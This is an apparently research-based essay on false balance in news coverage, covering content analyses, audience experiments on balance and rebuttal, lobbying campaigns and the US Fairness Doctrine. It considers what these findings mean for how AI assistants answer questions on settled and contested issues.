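The best-known measurement of false balance is the Boykoffs' study of global warming coverage in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* from 1988 to 2002. They read 636 of the 3,543 news stories these papers ran on the subject. In 340 of them, the reporter discussed whether humans were contributing to the warming. The Boykoffs coded a story as balanced if it gave "roughly equal attention" to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations explained all of the warming.

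By this rule, 53 per cent of the 340 stories were balanced. Another 35 per cent mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution, which is weight-of-evidence reporting. About 6 per cent presented only the human contribution, and another 6 per cent stressed doubts about it. In 1988 and 1989 most stories emphasised human influence. The UN's climate panel published its first assessment in 1990. Balanced stories became the norm from that year, as a small group of sceptical scientists and spokespeople began to appear in the news, even though the scientific case for human influence was getting stronger.

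The Boykoffs also examined 367 stories about what should be done, 78 per cent of which gave roughly equal attention to cautious and urgent courses of action. They count this as bias too, arguing that scientists agreed on the need for immediate and mandatory measures. The blog Inkstain (2008) accepts that the study found significant problems in how journalists described the science, but objects that it confuses scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done. This objection seems right, because whether a government should force factories to cut emissions depends on costs and values as well as on physics. The 53 per cent figure is therefore good evidence of false balance, but the 78 per cent figure is not. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which the Boykoffs list among industry lobby groups, made a more sweeping complaint in *Journalistic Balancing Act?*, accusing them of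 making a case for censorship. But reporters can tell readers where most climate scientists stand without silencing the others.

The pattern later faded. *Flogging a dead norm?*, a 2007 study by Maxwell Boykoff, found that US newspapers still diverged significantly from the scientific consensus in 2003 and 2004 but less so in the next two years, while British papers showed no major divergence from 2003 to 2006. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) covered 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand from 2005 to 2019. Two people independently coded each of 4,856 articles, of which 2,662 took some view of what causes climate change. Ninety per cent of these reflected the scientific consensus, 6 per cent treated human and natural causes as equals, and 4 per cent denied or played down the human role. These shares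 varied widely between papers.

| Newspaper | Reflects the consensus | False balance | Denies or minimises human influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Toronto Star* | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| *Guardian* and *Observer* | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| *New York Times* | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| *Daily Mail* and *Mail on Sunday* | 73% | 9% | 19% |
| *Daily Telegraph* and *Sunday Telegraph* (Australia) | 71% | 15% | 13% |
| *National Post* (Canada) | 71% | 9% | 20% |

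The fall from 53 per cent to 6 probably exaggerates the change. McAllister and colleagues included editorials and letters, which are not expected to be balanced, and their American sample left out the *Wall Street Journal*. They also counted an article as accurate if it took human influence for granted while discussing something else, such as a senator's plan to cap emissions. Still, the direction is clear, and it shows that newsrooms can drop the habit of balance on a factual question. McAllister and colleagues also warn that opponents of climate policy have moved from denying the science towards attacking particular measures, where the balance norm is much easier to justify.

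### Vaccines, death panels and expert agreement

Results for other topics depend heavily on what researchers mean by balance. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a paper, since retracted, that suggested a link between the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella and autism. In *Questions of Accuracy and Balance* (2008), Christopher Clarke of Cornell University examined how elite British and American newspapers covered the idea from 1998 to 2006. According to CJR's *Sticking with the truth* (2013), Clarke classed 60 per cent of the British articles and 49 per cent of the American ones as balanced. But an article counted as balanced if it mentioned both views *or neither*, so the figures include stories that presented no dispute and aren't rates of false balance. Forty-one per cent of the American articles only disputed the link, which leaves about 10 per cent that only supported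 it. In Britain, more of the one-sided articles supported the link than disputed it.

Political reporters had a similar problem in August 2009. Sarah Palin, the 2008 Republican vice-presidential candidate, wrote on Facebook that under President Obama's health reform a "death panel" of bureaucrats would decide who deserved care. *What “Death Panels” Can Teach Us About Health Misinformation* (Altman, 2024) traces the claim to a provision that would have let Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, pay doctors to discuss end-of-life issues with patients. Fact-checkers at PolitiFact rejected Palin's claim within three days.

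Matthew Schafer and the political scientist Regina Lawrence analysed more than 700 articles that the 50 largest US newspapers ran over the following five weeks. Schafer (2011), in *Sarah Palin's 2009 "death panel" claims*, reports that journalists called the claim false in their own words in about 40 per cent of the news stories. Almost three-quarters of those stories gave no reason, so only about one story in ten both rejected the claim and explained why. In 30 per cent of the stories that rejected it, the reporter still set out each side's arguments.

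Schafer concludes that journalists were following two conflicting rules. *Procedural objectivity* requires them to quote the competing sides, and *substantive objectivity* requires them to check who is right. For an assistant, the first would produce a balanced answer and the second a weight-of-evidence summary. A reporter who tries to follow both at once may confuse readers more than one who follows either alone. Schafer adds that repeating a claim can also establish it as an important topic of debate, which is a form of agenda-setting. The example also involves a vacuum, though journalists' neutrality didn't create it. An NBC correspondent remarked at the time that the White House had left Congress to write the bill and misinformation was filling the gap.

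Omitting expert agreement may matter more than balancing opposing views. Merkley (2020) argues in *Are Experts (News)Worthy?* that expert agreement seldom makes news because reporters prefer novelty and drama to context. The dissertation behind the article, Merkley's *When experts talk, does anyone listen?*, covers more than 280,000 stories on ten issues on which experts widely agree. Journalists hardly ever mentioned the agreement, and when they did, it usually appeared among the claims and counterclaims of opposing politicians. Most readers of these stories therefore could not learn from them that the experts agreed, whether or not the reporter gave both sides.

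### What the BBC changed

The BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, has a formal duty of impartiality. In 2011 the BBC Trust, then its governing body, published a review by the geneticist Steve Jones of how that duty applied to science coverage. Jones thought highly of the coverage in general, but found that programme-makers sometimes applied the impartiality guidelines too rigidly and gave marginal opinions more attention than they deserved. His examples included climate change and the vaccine scare.

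The BBC appointed its first science editor and sent senior staff to workshops on how to weigh scientific opinion. But in 2018 its director of news still had to remind journalists that impartiality didn't require them to put a climate change denier on air for balance. The guidance still allowed sceptics to take part in arguments about how fast the climate will change or what governments should do. Inkstain drew a similar distinction against the Boykoffs, and it allowed the BBC to give up false balance on the science while staying neutral on policy.

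### Lobbies that wanted balance

The evidence so far shows a routine that could help interested parties, and internal documents show that some industries planned to use it. *Special Interests and the Media* (Shapiro, 2014) describes how the Tobacco Institute, the American tobacco industry's lobby, responded in the 1980s to growing concern about secondhand smoke by forming a "Scientific Witness Team" of paid consultants. A 1988 document shows that the lobby expected a wider group of experts, including 14 academics, to tour the media, write critiques of unwelcome research and appear on talk shows, "often in debate formats".

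Ten years later someone leaked a plan that a public relations representative of the American Petroleum Institute had drafted with other opponents of climate action. They proposed to recruit and train five independent scientists and to brief science writers in the 20 largest media markets. The Boykoffs report that the budget for media relations was $600,000, and that the planners intended to measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. A conscientious reporter could raise that percentage by quoting both camps, without taking the industry's side.

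These documents are the most direct support in the news literature for the claim that partisans exploit neutrality. They show what each campaign intended and the methods it chose, but not how much it achieved. The oil industry's plan was a draft, and by 1998 balanced stories on climate change had been common for eight years, so it can't have started the pattern. Counts of who gets into print suggest that such efforts did work. From 2000 to 2010, the ten leading US newspapers cited two prominent climate sceptics, Fred Singer and Frederick Seitz, a combined 31 per cent as often as the most-cited scientist on the other side. McAllister and colleagues also cite Wetts (2020), who found that press releases against climate action got about twice as much coverage in three national papers as those in favour.

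The economist Shapiro modeled how false balance arises. In the model, a journalist asks a randomly chosen expert about a scientific question, then invites a comment from whichever interested party the answer hurts. If that party has an expert, the journalist prints both views. The party can recruit an expert cheaply when scientists are divided, but when they agree, it must pay a good deal to make someone pass for an authority.

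Suppose newspapers run one story on each of 100 scientific questions, and experts agree on 80 of them. If interested parties recruit opponents only on the 20 disputed questions, 20 stories have two sides, and a reader who sees one can correctly infer that experts are divided. If lobbies also pay for an opponent on 20 of the settled questions, 40 stories have two sides, and half of those wrongly suggest that experts are divided. If they pay for one on all 80, every story has two sides, and readers can no longer use the format to tell which questions are settled.

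Lobbies have the most reason to pay when a lot of money is at stake. They also have more reason to pay when experts are likely to agree, because readers will then take a single unchallenged expert to speak for the whole field. The model therefore predicts that balanced reporting works well on most scientific questions but fails on the ones with the greatest stakes and the clearest answers. The journalist in the model also has a motive like the one Tuchman described, since a reporter who wants to avoid looking opinionated is safest with a story that leaves the question open.

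### What counting articles cannot show

A content analysis measures what newspapers print, and it takes experiments to test how that affects what readers believe. Opinion polls don't settle the question either. Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) cites surveys in which the American public strongly accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate, despite years of balanced coverage. But belief in death panels was 30 per cent in one August poll and 41 per cent in mid-September, after hundreds of articles, many of which had called the claim false. Schafer cautions that the data can't show whether the coverage was responsible.

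CJR describes a study by Philadelphia epidemiologists that compared American vaccination rates with news coverage of the claim linking vaccines to autism. Vaccinations had begun to fall years before the coverage took off in 2001, which suggests that the coverage did not start the decline. Shapiro finds that people agree less with the scientific consensus on climate change in countries whose journalists hold more strongly to balance, but the many other differences between countries could explain this. Merkley offers a rival explanation for climate scepticism in the United States. In an analysis of more than 26,000 stories, scepticism and polarisation rose and fell with how often party leaders featured in the coverage. If people were following their party's politicians, a reporter who weighed the evidence more carefully might have changed few minds.

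No one can count the articles that newspapers would have run without the objectivity norm. Some of the space that went to climate sceptics might have gone to scientists, and some to the opinions of newspaper owners.

The choice of topics also limits these studies. To call a balanced story misleading, a coder has to know what an accurate one would contain. Researchers therefore study climate science, vaccines and an invented panel, where the answer is not in serious doubt. They have shown that balance can mislead on settled questions, but they cannot use the same method to show that it does harm on abortion or rent control.

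### The case for the routine

Critics of objectivity tend to compare it with careful reporting of the evidence. *Fighting Objectivity* (1992), a study of newspaper language in the Persian Gulf War, argues that objectivity is bound to fall short of its promises. But the reformers whom Streckfuss describes would have agreed that journalists can't be free of bias. They saw this bias as the reason to have rules. The partisan press that Fuller describes is one example of journalism without such rules.

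The figures from McAllister and colleagues offer some support. The three least accurate newspapers all lean to the right, and all three had problems besides false balance. In two of them, the *National Post* and the *Daily Mail*, articles that denied or minimised human influence were about twice as common as articles with false balance. Some of these were opinion pieces, which the objectivity norm doesn't cover. Even so, the worst coverage in the sample came more from taking the wrong side than from taking no side, and a newspaper that abandons balance may replace it with its owner's politics.

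Balance also protects claims that sound fringe but turn out to be true. CJR recounts how a Finnish researcher was ridiculed for months for suggesting that Pandemrix, a flu vaccine, had caused an outbreak of narcolepsy among children in Europe. Other studies later confirmed the link. Some scientists told Reuters that the autism scare had made them slower to credit such reports. A newsroom that had learned only to ignore critics of vaccines would have missed the story. Reporters with the time and training to weigh evidence case by case might have caught it.

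### How assistants differ from reporters

Reporters have to quote people because much of the news is what people say. An AI assistant answers questions, and can say that vaccines don't cause autism without quoting an activist or a doctor. It can also consult research quickly, and the user can then ask which side has the better evidence. The practical excuse for balance, that the writer has no means of checking the claims, is therefore much weaker for an assistant than for a reporter.

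The defensive motive carries over better, since a developer accused of political bias can point to two paragraphs of equal length, much as Tuchman's reporters pointed to two quotations. Models also learn from news archives in which lobbies' experts already appear, although a lobby can't get its expert into an assistant's answer by returning a journalist's call. Outsiders would find an assistant's answers harder to study than news coverage, because an assistant writes a new answer for each user, usually in a conversation nobody else sees, while a newspaper prints the same story for all its readers and keeps a copy.

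## Experiments with news audiences: what happens when nobody adjudicates

In an experiment with news readers, the researcher randomly assigns each reader a version of a story. If people who read a balanced version end up less sure of a fact than people who read another version, the difference between the versions is the most likely cause.

### Balance on a settled question

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles. One gave claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, two each gave only one side, and the fourth was about something unrelated. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided. That belief statistically accounted for their lower certainty, so the article seems to have worked more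 by making experts appear to disagree than by making the case against vaccines convincing.

*The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), a similar experiment on 320 undergraduates, also asked whether they would have their future children vaccinated. Those who read both sides were less likely to say they would. Answers about hypothetical children, given minutes after reading an article, may not predict decisions in a clinic, but the effect was in the direction critics of false balance would expect.

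These readers may not have been careless. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, a philosophy paper, points out that a news report can be a lay reader's only evidence of what specialists think. Someone who reads one expert on each side and knows nothing else might reasonably conclude that the field is split. If the only problem is that readers don't know how many specialists take each side, telling them should solve it.

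### When readers know the true numbers

Koehler (2016, *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*) tested that remedy under very favourable conditions. He gave every participant an exact count of the experts on each side, and also gave some of them a pair of opposing comments. The comments added nothing to the count, so they should not have changed anyone's estimate of how far the experts agreed.

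The clearest version used a real panel of economists at leading American universities, who regularly say whether they agree with statements about policy. Koehler chose two statements on which nearly all of them agreed and two that divided them. He recruited 402 Americans online, showed each of them one statement with the percentage of economists who gave each response, and asked how much the panel agreed. He also asked how likely two randomly chosen economists were to share an opinion, and how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement. People can use the percentages to work out good answers to the last two questions. For the carbon tax statement, for example, the chance that two economists match is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87 per cent.

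| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Chance that two economists match | Expected to agree out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% | 19 |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% | 17 |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% | 8 |
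| A higher federal minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% | 8 |

The control group saw only the percentages. The other group also read a comment from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed, with labels that made clear how Koehler had picked them. On the carbon tax, the 2 per cent of economists who disagreed therefore got as much space as the 93 per cent who agreed.

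The comments blurred the difference between the settled statements and the disputed ones. They lowered perceived agreement mainly on the carbon tax and taxi fares, and changed it little on automation and the minimum wage. People who had read them were also less likely to think there was enough agreement on the settled statements to guide government policy. Whether the percentages came before or after the comments made no difference to perceived agreement. The effects were small, at about 3 per cent of the variation in perceived agreement and 2 per cent on the policy question, after setting aside the influence of the other factors. The blurring was clear when Koehler asked directly about agreement, weaker when he asked about the pair of random economists, and too small to distinguish from chance when he asked about the 20 further economists.

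He had already found the same pattern with films. In three studies, participants saw how many critics had reviewed each of ten unnamed films favourably, unfavourably or in between, and estimated its overall score out of 100. Some also read an extract from the most positive review and one from the most negative. In the first study, the extracts lowered the average estimate for well-reviewed films only slightly, from 90.0 to 88.4. They reduced the separation between good and mediocre films by about 0.3 standard deviations in the first two studies, and by about 0.6 in the third, where participants had to rate each extract before estimating the score. The larger effect in the third study matters for journalism, and probably for AI assistants, because readers usually notice a quotation more than a figure in a subordinate clause. Participants in that study who had read opposing extracts also rated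 the critics' general level of agreement more than a standard deviation lower than those who had not.

Koehler's studies don't establish why this happens. People may fail to account for how an example was chosen. In an older experiment that he cites, viewers watched an interview with a prison guard they knew was unusually cruel, and still drew conclusions about guards in general. Alternatively, opposing comments from two experts might leave readers with a feeling of conflict, which they project onto the experts' whole profession.

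Earlier research on balance and uncertainty was more mixed. Koehler describes a 2004 study by Corbett and Durfee in which a dissenting expert's comments had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed, although references to conflicting studies did. In another, by Jensen and Hurley, opposing articles made readers less certain about one scientific controversy and more certain about a different one. So the distortion doesn't occur with every subject and format. But Koehler's design is the harder test, since all participants could see the correct figures.

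### Whether a statement about the evidence repairs the damage

Three experiments on climate change in *When Fairness Is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) offer a more hopeful result. Participants saw contrarian claims either alone or alongside the views of climate scientists. The claims lowered their estimates of expert consensus in both cases, whether or not the contrarian had any expertise. But participants who afterwards read a statement about the weight of evidence showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs and perceptions moved closer to the science. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021) reports that the two researchers recommend such statements to journalists, partly because the statements leave room for fringe voices.

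This finding may be compatible with Koehler's, even though Koehler's participants had the weight of evidence in exact figures and still misjudged it. The two findings answer different questions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader starts out believing that 80 per cent of climate scientists accept human-caused warming. A balanced article lowers the estimate to 70, and a statement of the true consensus then raises it to 85. Without the balanced article, the same statement would have raised it to 90. The reader ends up 5 points above the starting estimate but 5 points below the estimate the statement alone would have produced, which is the comparison in Koehler's design. A statement of consensus can therefore help without fully cancelling the distortion, though differences in wording or subject could also explain the results.

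Messages about consensus also have some effect when no contrarian appears. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* reports a 2015 experiment on 206 American adults, of whom 163 read that medical scientists agree on vaccine safety and 43 did not. Those who read the message estimated scientific agreement at 90 per cent on average, against 84 per cent in the control group. They also believed less in a link between vaccines and autism, scoring 2.15 against 3.07 on the study's rating scale, a gap of roughly half a standard deviation. The control group was small, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

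Rode and colleagues (2021) conclude that consensus messages about climate change raise people's estimates of the consensus, with some exceptions, but that the evidence on other attitudes is less clear. Some experiments find that people who read such a message believe more firmly in global warming or support more action against it, and others find no effect. Support for a policy depends partly on values, so the mixed results aren't surprising.

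PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* describes two newer experiments in which even audiences that strongly supported climate science were vulnerable to brief misinformation about it. In one experiment, both groups read a consensus message before the misinformation, and that message may have weakened the misinformation's effect.

These results favour an assistant summarising the weight of evidence on a settled question over giving a plain balanced answer. They also suggest that one sentence about consensus won't always undo the effect of giving each side a paragraph of equal length, so the answer's layout probably matters as well as its content.

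### When nobody says who is right

Readers who can't tell which side is right may also lose confidence that they can find out the truth in politics. Raymond Pingree, a communication researcher then at Ohio State University, called this confidence *epistemic political efficacy*. Ohio State University's *Passive News Reports May Lead Readers To Feel They Can't Find The Truth* (2011) describes his experiment, in which people who read an article that merely listed competing factual claims became more likely to doubt that they could work out what was true.

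Critics of neutrality can use this finding to make their case without showing that anyone believes a falsehood. A voter who has concluded that the truth can't be found has little reason to check what a campaign says, and might fall back on party loyalty instead. Pingree measured the doubt but not these consequences, which remain a conjecture.

In 2014 Pingree, Dominique Brossard and Douglas McLeod compared "he said, she said" articles with articles in which the journalist *adjudicated* by telling readers what the facts were. Adjudication corrected some factual beliefs. Readers also thought better of the article, felt it met more of their need for information and were more inclined to use such news again. But adjudication reduced epistemic political efficacy among readers who were less interested in the issues. The American Press Institute's summary for journalists reports that uninterested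 readers found politics more complicated after reading the adjudicated article than after reading the "he said, she said" version.

The efficacy results point in opposite directions for different readers, which weakens any claim that people in general need a referee. An assistant may have an advantage over a newspaper here, since someone who types a question usually has some interest in the answer. The Institute also suggested that researchers test disputes in which the facts clearly favour one side. Readers are most likely to suspect the referee of bias in those disputes.

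*Checking facts and fighting back* (Pingree, Watson and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment in which people used an online news portal for five days. The researchers varied whether the portal carried fact checks and whether it carried articles defending journalism against accusations of bias. Only when those articles also appeared did fact checks improve trust in the media, intention to keep using news, and epistemic political efficacy, which is people's confidence that they can find the truth about politics. Republicans, Democrats and independents responded alike. A firm answer from an AI assistant may therefore not be enough to win over a sceptical audience, though explaining how it reached the answer could serve part of the same purpose as the articles.

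### The absent advocate

The experiments most relevant to the charge that neutrality cedes influence are about public debates. Scientists often wonder whether to debate someone who rejects well-established science, since appearing gives the opponent some credibility but staying away leaves the claims unanswered. Schmid and Betsch (2019), in *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*, tested this choice in six online experiments with 1,773 participants in Germany and the United States.

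Five of the experiments concerned vaccination, and at least some of these used a made-up disease called dysomeria. Participants first rated their attitude to the vaccine and their intention to get it. They then heard or read an interview with a man who, in one version, argued that nobody should have to accept a vaccine that wasn't 100 per cent safe. For some of them, the discussion ended there. Others got a reply from an advocate for science, who took one of three approaches:

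- a *topic rebuttal*, which gave facts, such as the vaccine's safety record
- a *technique rebuttal*, which exposed the rhetorical trick, here the demand for a certainty that no medical treatment can offer
- both together.

Participants then rated their attitude and intention again. The denier did most harm when nobody replied. Attitudes fell by 0.49 standard deviations more than in the groups that heard a rebuttal, and intentions by 0.57 more. If the changes followed a bell curve, the typical person who heard a rebuttal would have kept more of their original attitude than about 69 per cent of those who heard none. Both kinds of rebuttal worked, and combining them had no clear extra benefit. Schmid and Betsch found no sign that rebuttals backfired. American conservatives lost more confidence than liberals when the denier went unanswered, but they also gained more from rebuttals, about 14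 points on a 100-point scale compared with 5 to 7 for liberals. Schmid and Betsch had not planned the study around that comparison, and they treat it as only suggestive.

The rebuttal reduced the damage but didn't remove it. In five of the six experiments, the debate usually left people less favourable than before, even when the advocate took part. The exception was the climate change experiment, where the denier weakened attitudes but had no detectable effect on intentions to act. Participants gave all their ratings straight after the debate, so the experiments didn't measure whether the damage or the repair lasts.

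The central result held up in the laboratory. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people, mostly German students, a mock television discussion in which the advocates for science either answered the denier or stayed silent. The denier again did more damage when the advocates stayed silent. The study also tested two ways for a broadcaster to signal the weight of evidence. Inviting five advocates and one denier, instead of three of each, had no reliable effect, even when all five advocates spoke. A short text beforehand that explained false balance did help, although it accounted for only 2 to 4 per cent of the variation on most measures and had no significant effect on attitudes in the last experiment. Participants seem to have been helped more by an explanation of the problem than by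 the number of speakers on each side, which they had to interpret for themselves.

Researchers still disagree about how well corrections work. A meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin found that attempts to debunk scientific misinformation were, on average, unsuccessful. L. H. Butler and colleagues replied in 2025 with *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, and Chan and Albarracin (2025) answered them in the same journal. The meta-analysis combined several kinds of study, and the result could easily depend on which groups are compared. People who see a correction may end up better informed than those who see only the falsehood, yet worse informed than those who never saw the falsehood. Both were true in Schmid and Betsch's debates. Critics of neutrality need only the first to be true, because they object to leaving falsehoods unanswered.

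### How far an assistant resembles an absent debater

Refusing to discuss a claim is much like not showing up to answer it. If someone has just read that a vaccine is dangerous and an assistant refuses to discuss it, they are left with only the claim. For that user, the experiments are a fair guide to the harm a refusal does, at least in the short term.

But everyone in the experiments had heard the denier, whereas many people who ask an assistant about a vaccine won't have heard the denier's claim. Schmid and Betsch acknowledge that an advocate should stay away from a debate if doing so would get it cancelled. An assistant is often in a similar position, because a user who hasn't heard the claim may hear it only if the assistant repeats it.

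This means a balanced answer can do more harm than a refusal. Suppose that a claim against a vaccine lowers people's willingness to get it by 10 points if unanswered and by 4 if rebutted, and that 30 per cent of users have already heard the claim. If the assistant refuses to answer, those users keep the full loss, an average of 3 points across all users. A balanced answer that presents the claim with a good rebuttal exposes everyone to it, so the average loss is 4 points. The balanced answer does more harm whenever fewer than 40 per cent of users have already heard the claim. If the assistant instead explains the evidence and discusses the claim only with users who bring it up, the average loss falls to 1.2 points. These figures are illustrative, and they favour the balanced answer, because an answer that endorses neither side would probably protect people less than an advocate who says plainly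 that the claim is wrong.

The debates also compare silence with a firm reply and have no condition in which a neutral host sets out both cases, so they are better evidence about refusals than about balanced answers. A firm reply also doesn't have to give a verdict on policy. The advocate in the vaccine debates did recommend vaccination, but the topic rebuttal relied on facts about safety that a weight-of-evidence summary could include without recommending vaccination.

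These experiments, like the counts of articles, provide little evidence about abortion or the death penalty, where nobody can count a shift in opinion as harm. If an audience hears only a speaker who defends abortion rights, it will probably move towards that speaker's view, but a balanced answer would present the opposing case too.

### What people think about

The experiments so far measured conclusions or confidence. In 1982, Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder published the best-known experiments on influence over attention. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch a recorded television newscast on each of four days, without telling them that the recordings had been edited. In the first experiment, which had only 28 participants, some saw newscasts with added stories about weaknesses in America's defences. Among those viewers, defence rose from sixth to second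 in a list of eight national problems. In the second, with 44 participants, added stories about pollution raised it from fifth to second. Extra coverage of inflation changed nothing, probably because people already ranked it at or near the top.

Viewers who had seen the added defence stories also gave more weight to Jimmy Carter's record on defence when they judged his overall performance as president, an effect political scientists call *priming*. A newscast could therefore affect a politician's standing without criticising or praising them.

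Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White showed in 2017 that real news outlets can do something similar on a much larger scale. They persuaded 48 American outlets, most of them small, to take part in a 35-round experiment. In each round, a few outlets agreed to publish stories on the same broad policy area, such as immigration or climate. The researchers chose at random which of two weeks the stories would run in and used the other week as the comparison. Over the week of publication, social media posts about the subject rose by about 63 per cent of a normal day's total, and the balance of opinion in them moved about 2 percentage points towards the position of the articles. Posts come from people who like to discuss politics in public, so they are weaker evidence of what everyone else thinks.

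Both studies complicate the case for having assistants take positions instead of abstaining. A handful of small outlets could increase discussion of a subject by acting together, and a partisan network could do the same. If its stories about crimes by immigrants led people to ask an assistant about them, an accurate account of crime rates might correct their conclusions. But it would not necessarily make them think about the subject less, and a long answer could even make it seem more important. Taking a position can do little to counter that kind of influence, because the partisans have already chosen what people are asking about.

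## Neutrality rules for broadcasters and online platforms

Experiments on audiences last for minutes or days, and the researchers decide who speaks. Governments and technology companies have tried neutrality for much longer and on millions of people, by requiring broadcasters to air opposing views or by removing editorial judgement from how platforms choose posts. Some later reversed these policies, so we can compare results before and after. Other things usually changed at the same time, so few of these comparisons isolate the effect of neutrality. But they show how campaigns and lobbies behave once they know that a broadcaster or platform has promised not to take sides.

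### What the Fairness Doctrine required

American regulators required radio stations to abstain from taking sides before they required balance. In the early 1940s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, let a right-wing New England network keep a licence after the network promised to stop broadcasting editorials. The resulting "Mayflower Doctrine" barred stations from taking positions of their own. The economists Hazlett and Sosa (1998), in *"Chilling" the Internet?*, argue that the doctrine shielded President Roosevelt's New Deal from criticism on the air, which fits Andrew Hall's point that neutrality favours the status quo.

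In 1949 the FCC reversed course and adopted the Fairness Doctrine. Stations could now express opinions, but they had to cover controversial issues that mattered to their communities and allow a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views. The doctrine never required equal time for the other side, although people often think it did, as an opinion piece in Common Dreams (2021) points out. Equal time is a separate rule about candidates for office.

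The FCC enforced the two duties very differently. According to its *Fairness Report* (1985), the FCC had only once upheld a complaint that a station had neglected an important issue. Nearly all its orders went to stations that had aired one side of an issue without the other. A station therefore faced less risk of a complaint if it covered little controversy.

Complaints were expensive for broadcasters even when they failed. When someone accused KREM-TV in Spokane, Washington, of one-sided coverage of a bond issue for an international exposition, the FCC took 20 months to clear the station. KREM spent at least $20,000 on lawyers and 481 hours of its executives' and journalists' time. Spokane's three television stations together reported profits of about $494,000 in 1972. NBC spent about $100,000 over four years successfully defending a documentary on abuses in private pensions.

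Much of the testimony that stations avoided controversy came from broadcasters, who wanted the doctrine abolished. But some of the most convincing evidence came from one of the doctrine's supporters, the Public Media Center, which helped campaign groups get airtime. It described an anti-nuclear coalition that threatened to challenge stations' licences. The stations offered to discuss the coalition's views on a talk show, but the coalition insisted on running its own advertisements free of charge, and the stations agreed.

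### How partisans used the rule

Political parties learned to use complaints against hostile broadcasters. In the early 1960s the Democrats funded a committee that demanded free reply time whenever a conservative broadcaster denounced the nuclear test-ban treaty. They then did the same in the 1964 presidential election, and Hazlett and Sosa report that the effort produced 1,035 letters to stations and 1,678 hours of free airtime. Bill Ruder, a Kennedy administration official, said the aim was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to continue.

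One of these complaints reached the Supreme Court. In November 1964 a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast an attack by the preacher Billy James Hargis on Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about the Republican presidential candidate, Barry Goldwater. The station offered Cook 15 minutes of airtime for $7.50, the price Hargis had paid, but Cook wanted it free. In 1969 the Court ruled for Cook and upheld the doctrine. The justices did not know that the Democratic National Committee had ordered 50,000 copies of the book in advance and helped Cook with the complaints. Most of the stations that had carried Hargis's programme dropped it.

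Republicans did much the same under President Nixon. The White House aide Charles Colson phoned the heads of CBS about once a month, and allies of the administration challenged the licences of the *Washington Post*'s television stations in Florida. In 1973 CBS stopped following presidential speeches with immediate analysis. Its chairman denied giving in to pressure, but the network resumed the analysis a few months later, after someone leaked a memo about a White House meeting. Lobbies also used the doctrine. When the drinks industry bought advertisements against a California bottle-recycling measure, the measure's supporters demanded free airtime from 500 stations, and two-thirds of the stations then refused the industry's advertisements.

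These partisans exploited a neutrality rule by using the threat of complaints to silence their opponents. Critics of neutral assistants describe a different problem, in which partisans fill the silence that neutrality leaves. An assistant owes nobody free airtime, so complaints would have the same effect on it only if its developer feared accusations of bias enough to drop a subject.

### What followed repeal

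The FCC abandoned the fairness doctrine in August 1987, having concluded that it "contravenes the First Amendment", the constitutional protection of free speech (quoted in *In Stark Contravention of Its Purpose*).

Partisans gained influence on radio after the fairness doctrine's balance requirement was removed, the opposite of what should have happened if the requirement had been helping them. Hazlett and Sosa found that news, talk and public affairs made up 4.3 per cent of AM formats in 1975, about 6.7 per cent in 1987 and 27.6 per cent in 1995. They take the jump as strong evidence that the doctrine had suppressed discussion. Their FM figures make this less certain, since the doctrine had applied there too and the share rose only from 4.6 to 7.4 per cent over the same twenty years. Music sounds better on FM, which gave AM stations a reason to switch to talk with or without the doctrine.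 Satellites had also made it cheap for a small station to carry a national host.

Television seems to have moved the other way. A group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader studied 217 stations and found that they gave 51 per cent less time to issue-based public affairs in 1988 than in 1979 (Los Angeles Times, 1989). The FCC rejected the finding, and the comparison begins eight years before repeal, so earlier deregulation could explain much of the fall. A survey in the same article is more informative about balance. Parts of the doctrine still applied to ballot measures after 1987, but many stations didn't know it. Of the stations that knew, 98 per cent agreed to present opposing views, compared with 56 per cent of those that thought none of the doctrine still applied. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the rule probably made coverage more balanced, even if it also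 made it more timid.

The new talk shows leaned heavily to the right. Pienkny (2025), in *From the Dial to the Aisle*, reports that the number of talk stations rose from 127 to 633 in the ten years after repeal. Pienkny estimated the effect on elections using the fact that talk radio grew most in markets that had little of it in 1980, where new shows met few established competitors. The quarter of counties with the most predicted growth shifted 4.1 percentage points further towards Republicans in presidential elections, and 5.8 points further in House elections, than the quarter with the least. The gap appeared by 1992 and lasted for decades, and the two groups had not been diverging before 1987. This is good evidence that conservative talk radio won votes. It doesn't show how much of that radio would have existed without repeal, because cheap satellite distribution arrived in the same decade.

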